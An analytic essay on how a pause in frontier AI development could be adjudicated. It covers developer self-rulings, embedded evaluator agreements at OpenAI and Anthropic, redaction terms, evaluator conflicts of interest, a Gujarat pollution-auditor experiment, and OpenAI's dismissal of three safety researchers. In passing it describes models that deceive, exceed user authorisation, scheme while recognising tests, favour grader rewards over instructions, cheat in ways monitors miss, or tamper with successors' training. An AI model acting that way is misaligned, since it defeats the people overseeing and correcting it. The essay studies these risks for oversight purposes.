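Developers sometimes rule against themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company decided its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking ability, which required stronger safeguards. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in the previous model and a readiness to go beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation is some evidence that an internal judge can say no, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the "normal course", because the model would not have been good for users. A better test would be whether a developer cancels a model that customers love when its safety staff distrust it.

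A company can also be held legally responsible for what it says. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so investors can now sue it over misleading statements too. This gives companies a good reason not to lie, but it does much less about the more likely problem that capable people who have worked on a method for a year sincerely believe it works, even if it doesn't.

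### What it costs to say no

Refusing to declare a problem solved is expensive, and the executive who signs the declaration is also responsible for the company's spending and competitive position. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost ground to rivals when it paused training in September, and that it later cited this setback as a reason for common standards.

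The same executives decide where safety staff sit in the organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research organisation and the head of safety left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The outlet counts that team as the third safety structure the company has dismantled. Other former leaders of safety teams have also left, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with any particular ruling, but internal reviewers know that leadership can reorganise their team.

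The developer also chooses the tests. The new tests OpenAI wrote for its long-running model were a sensible fix, but the company designed them to catch problems it had already seen, and an outsider might have tested for different ones.

Mistakes inside a company can also last. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic's August Risk Report downgraded the verdict the company had published in February. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers could have relied on the February verdict for six months before it appeared.

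### A promise to pause, rewritten

Anthropic once promised in its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz repeats a critic's description of the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

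The company's reason is that if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, it may lose its place at the frontier and its influence over how others behave, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic later summarized this as "you can't do safety from second place". The argument is serious, and a company that accepts it should say so openly, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic withdrew the original promise in the situation where it mattered most, when rivals were close and stopping would hurt the company, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

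OpenAI handled the same worry differently. Under the Preparedness Framework, it may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also find that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Its staff would still judge whether it had met these conditions, but outsiders know what the conditions are and can complain if OpenAI ignores them.

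Small revisions can matter too. Anthropic updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports, so "not crossed" may refer to different thresholds in the two reports. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra came near the Critical level. It had said earlier that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, so the rewrite need not have been an attempt to avoid the rules. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, but by then it may already have made a decision under the new rules.

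Reputation partly limits this freedom. Anthropic warned investors that departing from its safety commitments could cause a crisis among the public and its own employees, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. A pause agreement should lock in the version of the standard in force when the pause begins and require the other parties' consent to any change, rather than rely on reputation.

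### What to publish

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any answer about who controls an AI system should include a named owner, a date, a number and a tested stop. They wrote these criteria for decisions about AI in general, but the criteria also work for a declaration that a problem is solved.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the decision to belong to a named person with the authority to make it. "The CEO or a person designated by them" would not be enough, and neither would "Head of Safety", because that post can change hands. They also want a record, made before the decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and what the objectors said. Only an outside supervisor would receive an objector's name, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

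A declaration needs to state the date the arrangement took effect or will take effect, its own expiry date, and the version of the standard it was made under.

Someone outside the company must be able to measure the number. OpenAI has published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help establish a common way to track progress. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Publishing them was useful but does not meet this criterion. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after being challenged.

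The company must have used the stop or tested it under independent observation. If it has done neither, it should say so. OpenAI says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also stopped in practice. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that its September pause lasted until 1 October. That is better than a stop that has never been used, but the 35-second figure would be more convincing if OpenAI named an outsider who had watched a test.

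These criteria show who is responsible and whether anyone can intervene, but a developer could meet all of them and still be wrong about the science. A declaration should also include the exact claim, the evidence for it and the result that would refute it. Suppose Larkfield's chief scientist declares, under her own name, that its model cheats on fewer than one coding task in 1,000, and reports three cheats in 10,000 trials. She dates the declaration, sets it to lapse in a year and publishes the testing procedure. She discloses that a colleague objected that the tasks were too similar to the training tasks, and explains why she went ahead. She also reports that Larkfield last tested its stop procedure in March, with an outside evaluator watching, and that it took four minutes. The evaluator would then know to write tasks unlike the training tasks, and that a cheating rate of one in 1,000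 or more would refute the claim.

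## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

An outside evaluator who receives Larkfield's finished model can write harder tasks than Larkfield did, but she can't learn from the model alone how it came to behave as it does. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Such assessments work reasonably well for claims about capabilities. If a tester gets a model to break into a server, the model can break into servers, and it hardly matters how OpenAI trained it. The assessments work less well for claims about what a model is inclined to do.

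OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who breaks the law but covers his tracks so well that he looks as lawful as an honest trader, and more effective. The post says that models getting better at recognising tests may have distorted the results of the company's joint study with Apollo Research. More tests of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

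### What embedded access adds

Until recently, evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research argues that testing only that version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with its successor's training, before any outsider had seen it. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model and on what people do when a monitor raises an alarm, neither of which an evaluator can learn by questioning the model.

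Apollo Research's remedy is a "training-run assessment", an in-depth look at how a developer turned a raw model into the product it released. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI suggests why the intermediate versions of a model matter. Apollo reports that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A tester with only the final version could measure its preferences, but would not know that they had changed during training, or in which direction.

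Suppose an embedded evaluator examines the versions of a model that Larkfield saved during training and finds that, halfway through, the model cheated on 400 of 10,000 tasks. Larkfield then added a monitor that penalised cheating, and the rate fell to three in 10,000. The lower rate could mean that the model learned not to cheat, or that it learned to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. To investigate, the evaluator can read the model's attempts from after the change, look for tasks it solved suspiciously easily, and run a second monitor that wasn't used in training. A tester outside the company could at most run the second monitor, and only on the finished model.

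Apollo plans to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers that outsiders must do this work. Its reasons for examining training are valid whether outsiders or developers do it. But access doesn't guarantee understanding, as OpenAI's own engineers found with their agents' unauthorised traffic.

### Three weeks in the summer

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each embedded one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

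OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not disclose on their own whether the company had made redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

The evaluators found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An adjudicator should therefore treat the vulnerabilities as an outside finding and the fixes as a self-declaration, even though both appear in the same summary. The findings were also becoming outdated by the time they were published, because they described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding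 it during the evaluation.

The pilot was still useful, because two people found problems in three weeks that the company then said it had fixed. But someone who had to decide whether OpenAI's monitoring was good enough would have wanted the 61 pages and a second visit.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said in the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In that voluntary agreement, OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety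 controls.

Apollo's team will examine the four claims about subversion. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and specific periods, according to UA.News. Within those limits, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, and the results of training runs along with the available reasoning and rewards. It can also question intermediate versions of models.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and logs from the misalignment monitors. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. This freedom is valuable because a company that picks every question can steer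 evaluators away from problems it hasn't noticed as easily as from ones it has. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, and can ask for more access during the pilot, though OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It expects to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, but the details are not yet settled.

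Goodfire studies the internals of models. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but a judge should not count it as an independent check on whether they are safe.

The table compares the agreements with Apollo and Transluce with the summer pilot.

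| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR and Redwood (summer pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms? | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | How well does OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents work? |
| Team | Six people | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves | One researcher from each body |
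| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Models and data | Selected public and unreleased models, intermediate versions, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with raw reasoning; selected evaluations; many transcripts; safety case documents | Internal code and documentation |
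| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest candidates | The published terms list no staff interviews | Some technical staff |
| Publication | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess | One report under Transluce's editorial control, without results on internal-only models | A broad summary |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI could redact sensitive information |
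| If OpenAI refuses or redacts | Apollo can explain publicly how this limits its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a board committee, and can say publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions | The evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own |
| Account of the terms | Mowshowitz, UA.News | Transluce | CNA |

If everyone works full time, Apollo's six people will spend about 720 person-days at OpenAI over four months, roughly sixteen times the 44 in the summer pilot. The right to talk about limits, which METR and Redwood largely lacked, is the more important change.

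### What an employee says, and what the company will confirm

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in June. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to the shutdown. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo might report that it could not confirm how much of the period the monitors covered, and that its finding of no subversion in June is therefore weaker.

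There is a good case for this procedure, since engineers misremember things and one person's remark should not become a published fact about the company. A company can also be held to a formal statement, especially where the law forbids it to make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the procedure gives OpenAI a say over testimony that may be most useful when it embarrasses OpenAI. Apollo needs an engineer's account mainly when the logs are missing, and in those cases it depends on OpenAI's attestation.

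Other terms make candid talk less likely. Formal conversations must be on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. An employee with a complaint about a manager's safety decision would know that the company would hear about the conversation first. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not yet approved, which helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for.

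### Reading a redacted report

OpenAI can keep information from the public or from the evaluators. If OpenAI redacts a page that Apollo has read, Apollo can still use the page to reach its conclusion and can tell readers how much the missing evidence matters. If OpenAI withholds a dataset from Apollo, Apollo can report that it is missing, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have shown. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information might be unfavourable.

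How much a reader can infer from an evaluator's silence depends on whether the evaluator was free to speak. Suppose that 30 per cent of redacted reports omit something that would change a reader's mind, and that evaluators who are allowed to flag this do so in 80 per cent of those cases and never raise a false alarm. If such a report contains no warning, the chance that something important is missing falls to 0.06 / (0.70 + 0.06), or about 8 per cent. If the contract forbids warnings, the absence of one is no evidence that the report is complete, and the chance stays at 30 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work essential.

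The right has limits, because a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell whether "We found no evidence that training rewarded subversion" rests on ten thousand training episodes or ten million. Before the work starts, the parties could agree on a few facts that the developer may never redact, such as how many episodes the evaluators read, what dates those episodes covered and how many access requests the developer refused. Those facts would reveal few commercial secrets. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and their outcomes, which would provide some of this information. It also plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

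The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem, and a warning label would not fix it. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but everything it makes public will concern models that OpenAI has already released. A pause on frontier training would mostly depend on unreleased models, so an accurate public report might cover none of the models that a ruling was about. OpenAI does let Transluce send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the information will exist in a form that a judge could use.

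METR's November 2026 study of the pace of development at Anthropic was also published with its conclusions intact but its evidence redacted. Anthropic had a commercial reason for caution, since its rivals would like to know how fast it is moving and why. But readers can't rework the numbers, so they have to treat the study as expert testimony and trust it only as far as they trust METR's competence and candour. That may be enough for a newspaper reader, but it is weak support for a binding decision, and an adjudicator who relied on such a study should insist on seeing the redacted parts, in confidence if necessary. Findings of this kind also influence what people want governments to do. Boise State Public Radio says that one recent report about Anthropic using AI to speed up model development raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors, a prospect that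 has led some people in the field to call for regulation.

### Is this what Altman promised?

In September, Altman called the arrangement "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four bodies seem able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because evaluators can learn from them what they are missing. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

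OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. One reason for caution is that AI companies worry, as CNA notes, that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

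These are fair reasons for starting small, but the agreements still don't match the promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House Accord but not the September pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

The argument became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. According to Infobae, Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo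 can ask for more.

Both descriptions could be true, since the largest reinforcement learning run ever is still one part of one model's training. How much this matters depends on the claim. The records of that run are a sensible place to look for rewarded subversion, but they can't show whether another run rewarded it. They are little help in determining whether models attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in the logs of what staff asked models to do after training.

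In a memo, Nightingale's researchers call Apollo's access insufficient for what it has to check, and predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) says that Apollo had earlier described the terms as below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. UA.News reports that Apollo also called the pilot an ambitious first step.

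Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so an outsider can't yet judge which of them is right. A dated list of requests and answers would do much to settle the dispute. When it began, Transluce's six weeks were scheduled but had not started, and nobody had given a date for Apollo's final report.

### Evaluators report; they do not rule

Apollo Research can publish that it found subversion, and Transluce can publish that OpenAI's tests miss deception. But neither they nor METR and Goodfire can make a binding decision that an alignment subproblem is solved or unsolved, or prevent a training run from starting. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, both of which are part of OpenAI. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings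 have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

An adjudicator could give outside evaluators' reports weight without changing the evaluators' job. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the adjudicator should answer each of those questions with "not shown". Under the present agreements, OpenAI faces some embarrassment and perhaps an argument on social media if it refuses to share data. If a pause applied that rule, refusing would also keep the training run stopped. OpenAI would then have a reason of its own to share its logs, and evaluators would spend less time negotiating.

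The rule would also give evaluators new power. An evaluator that wanted the pause to continue could ask for something no company could reasonably hand over, such as every private message its employees ever sent, and then report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. So the adjudicator, rather than the evaluator, has to decide whether a refused request was reasonable and whether the missing material could have changed the answer. To do that, it needs the unredacted report, including any results on unreleased models, and a record of what the evaluator asked for. Under Transluce's agreement, the full findings already go to OpenAI's board committee. A pause agreement could require the developer to let the evaluator send the adjudicator a copy on the same day.

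## Who chooses and pays the judge

An adjudicator who decides which refusals were reasonable can keep a company's training run stopped or let it restart. Developers, rivals and campaigners all care about the outcome, and the adjudicator may too.

### Interests that can bend a verdict

An evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to write a report the developer will like, even if nobody mentions the next contract. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. A judge who owns shares in the developer gains if training resumes, and one who owns shares in a competitor may gain if it doesn't. Hoping for a job at the developer can also bias a judge, and in a field this small, the developer may be the best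 employer available.

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs its goodwill to get access again. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but no adjudicator should be in that position.

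Reputation can influence a judge as much as money can. Someone who has spent ten years arguing that reading models' internals will make the models safe will find it hard to rule that such a method has failed, and a long-standing critic of that work will have the same difficulty ruling that it has succeeded.

Other interests favour a longer pause. A judge who earns a monthly salary makes four times as much from a year of deliberation as from three months. Even a fixed fee per ruling can tempt a judge to rule "not shown", because the claimant will come back with better evidence and pay again. The staff of a body set up to run the pause may lose their jobs when it ends. A competitor that is catching up gains from every extra month. An expert who has told the public that the problem is decades from a solution would have to admit a mistake if it were ruled solved now.

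A judge can have an opinion about the pause without that in itself being a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post by Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, who had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She counted 1,385 other signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories. Barring them all would remove many of the people best able to judge. Asking what a person would lose if the verdict went the other way is more useful.

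### Auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether an auditor's report depends on who pays for it comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

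Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably often skipping measurements, even though the safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

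The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to come under new rules. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days later, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

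The researchers also back-checked some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73 per cent of them between three-quarters of the limit and the full limit. The back-checks found 59 per cent of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

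Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Better auditors joining the scheme does not fully explain the drop, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14 per cent.

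Actual pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those extreme readings were genuine.

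The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that each rule depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor; without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business; and without a high enough fee, the auditor could not afford to take the measurements.

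### What an alignment judge can copy

One popular proposal is for governments to license AI evaluators. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy non-profit, supports this, and told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on laboratories for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". A licence would help keep out incompetent evaluators, but the Gujarat results suggest that it would not be enough if the developer still chose and paid them. Gujarat's auditors already had certificates from the regulator, and many of their readings were still false.

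An adjudicator could copy random assignment, the central pool and the flat fee almost unchanged. Back-checks only partly carry over, because a second team can remeasure a chimney's smoke but has no instrument to measure whether a research problem is solved.

A second team can at least rerun the tests, and a saved model does not change between visits. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on Larkfield's model and falsifies ten of the results. If another team repeats ten tests chosen at random, it will miss all the false results only about 8 per cent of the time. The risk of being caught strongly deters lying, but repeating the tests can't show that the evaluator chose the right ones.

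A second panel could also rule on the same evidence without seeing the first verdict. Disagreement would show that the outcome depended on who was judging, but agreement might only mean that both panels had the same blind spot. Paying judges for accuracy works badly here because the real answer might not emerge until years later, perhaps in an accident. A bonus for agreeing with the second panel would reward judges for guessing their colleagues' verdict.

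Alignment research also has fewer potential judges to draw from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms at work in its first year, whereas METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If only four or five organisations can do the work, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them and need not care which one is drawn. Gujarat's auditors also had little reason to report a clean plant as polluting, but an alignment judge may have reasons to favour either verdict.

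### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026, evaluators and researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions.

Evaluators should be independent, which means that they control what they write and that they disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. No frontier company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings. Companies should give several evaluators with different expertise access and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

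The letter calls for openness about methods, findings and terms, with narrow redactions and direct communication with the company's board. It also calls for protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can count on even after they publish unfavorable findings. The last condition is that evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

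An adjudicator could adopt all five conditions, but they leave gaps. A developer may still pick its evaluators and pay them an ordinary fee, as Gujarat's plants did. The letter sets no cooling-off period, so evaluators may go straight from reporting on a company to working for it. It also contains nothing about an interest in prolonging a pause. Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, lead or work for organisations that would carry out the embedded evaluations, so the letter is partly a request by evaluators for more work. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but a pause agreement should add the safeguards that evaluators had no reason to request.

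### Money and people in autumn 2026

METR comes closest to meeting the letter's financial condition. It told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. With that funding, METR can afford to displease a developer. An adjudicator would still want to know who the donors are and what they hope a pause will achieve.

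Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need economic and operational independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This means, for example, that they should not hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, does not meet this standard. Anthropic funds its evaluation work directly, citing urgency, and has a partnership with Accenture to offer Claude to businesses and public bodies, which probably counts as the other significant business that the letter rules out. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, and it could start paying into a pool now.

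Anthropic puts newer evaluators on something like probation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that those on the lowest of three levels need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on that level, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review. Building trust gradually is reasonable, but an evaluator hoping to move up a level has much the same reason to worry about displeasing the company as one hoping for another contract. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but a regulator sends those examiners, whereas Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

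OpenAI also picks its assessors. According to Stan Ventures' summary of the company's 2025 policy, OpenAI pays them in money or subsidised computing time and never ties payment to the results. This meets the letter's ban on contingent payment, but an evaluator whose research programme depends on the subsidised computing time could still lose it.

Reuters reports that OpenAI wants assessors to disclose their conflicts of interest, and OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for them. Screening by the developer is a good way to catch assessors who are too close to a rival, but the developer has little reason to reject anyone for being too close to itself.

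The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator could still take a job at the company they had just evaluated. It would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

An offer to buy an evaluator can create a conflict of interest even if the evaluator refuses. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but anyone with shares in an evaluator could still hope for a second offer. The letter's ban on ownership would apply only after a sale. By then trust may already be damaged, as happened with Scale AI, which supplied training data to several laboratories. OpenAI and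 Google reportedly began winding down their work with it when Meta bought 49 per cent of the company, according to TIME's *How Meta’s $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on staff whose jobs depend on the developer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

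OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says its investigators identified the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. Over the summer, Greenblatt and Balesni had written similar proposals for companies to avoid models whose reasoning people can't read. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher on Signal. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

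OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It did not say what the breach was, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists unauthorised communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as violations, which is consistent with the company's account but does not prove it.

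All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He believes it actually fired him because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

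Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believe the researchers, but their opinion is not evidence of what the messages contained. The Information reported that OpenAI also dismissed two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, one from a safety team and one who had spent time on that team. Both episodes are equally consistent with a company that punishes critics and with one whose safety researchers talk to outsiders more than its rules allow.

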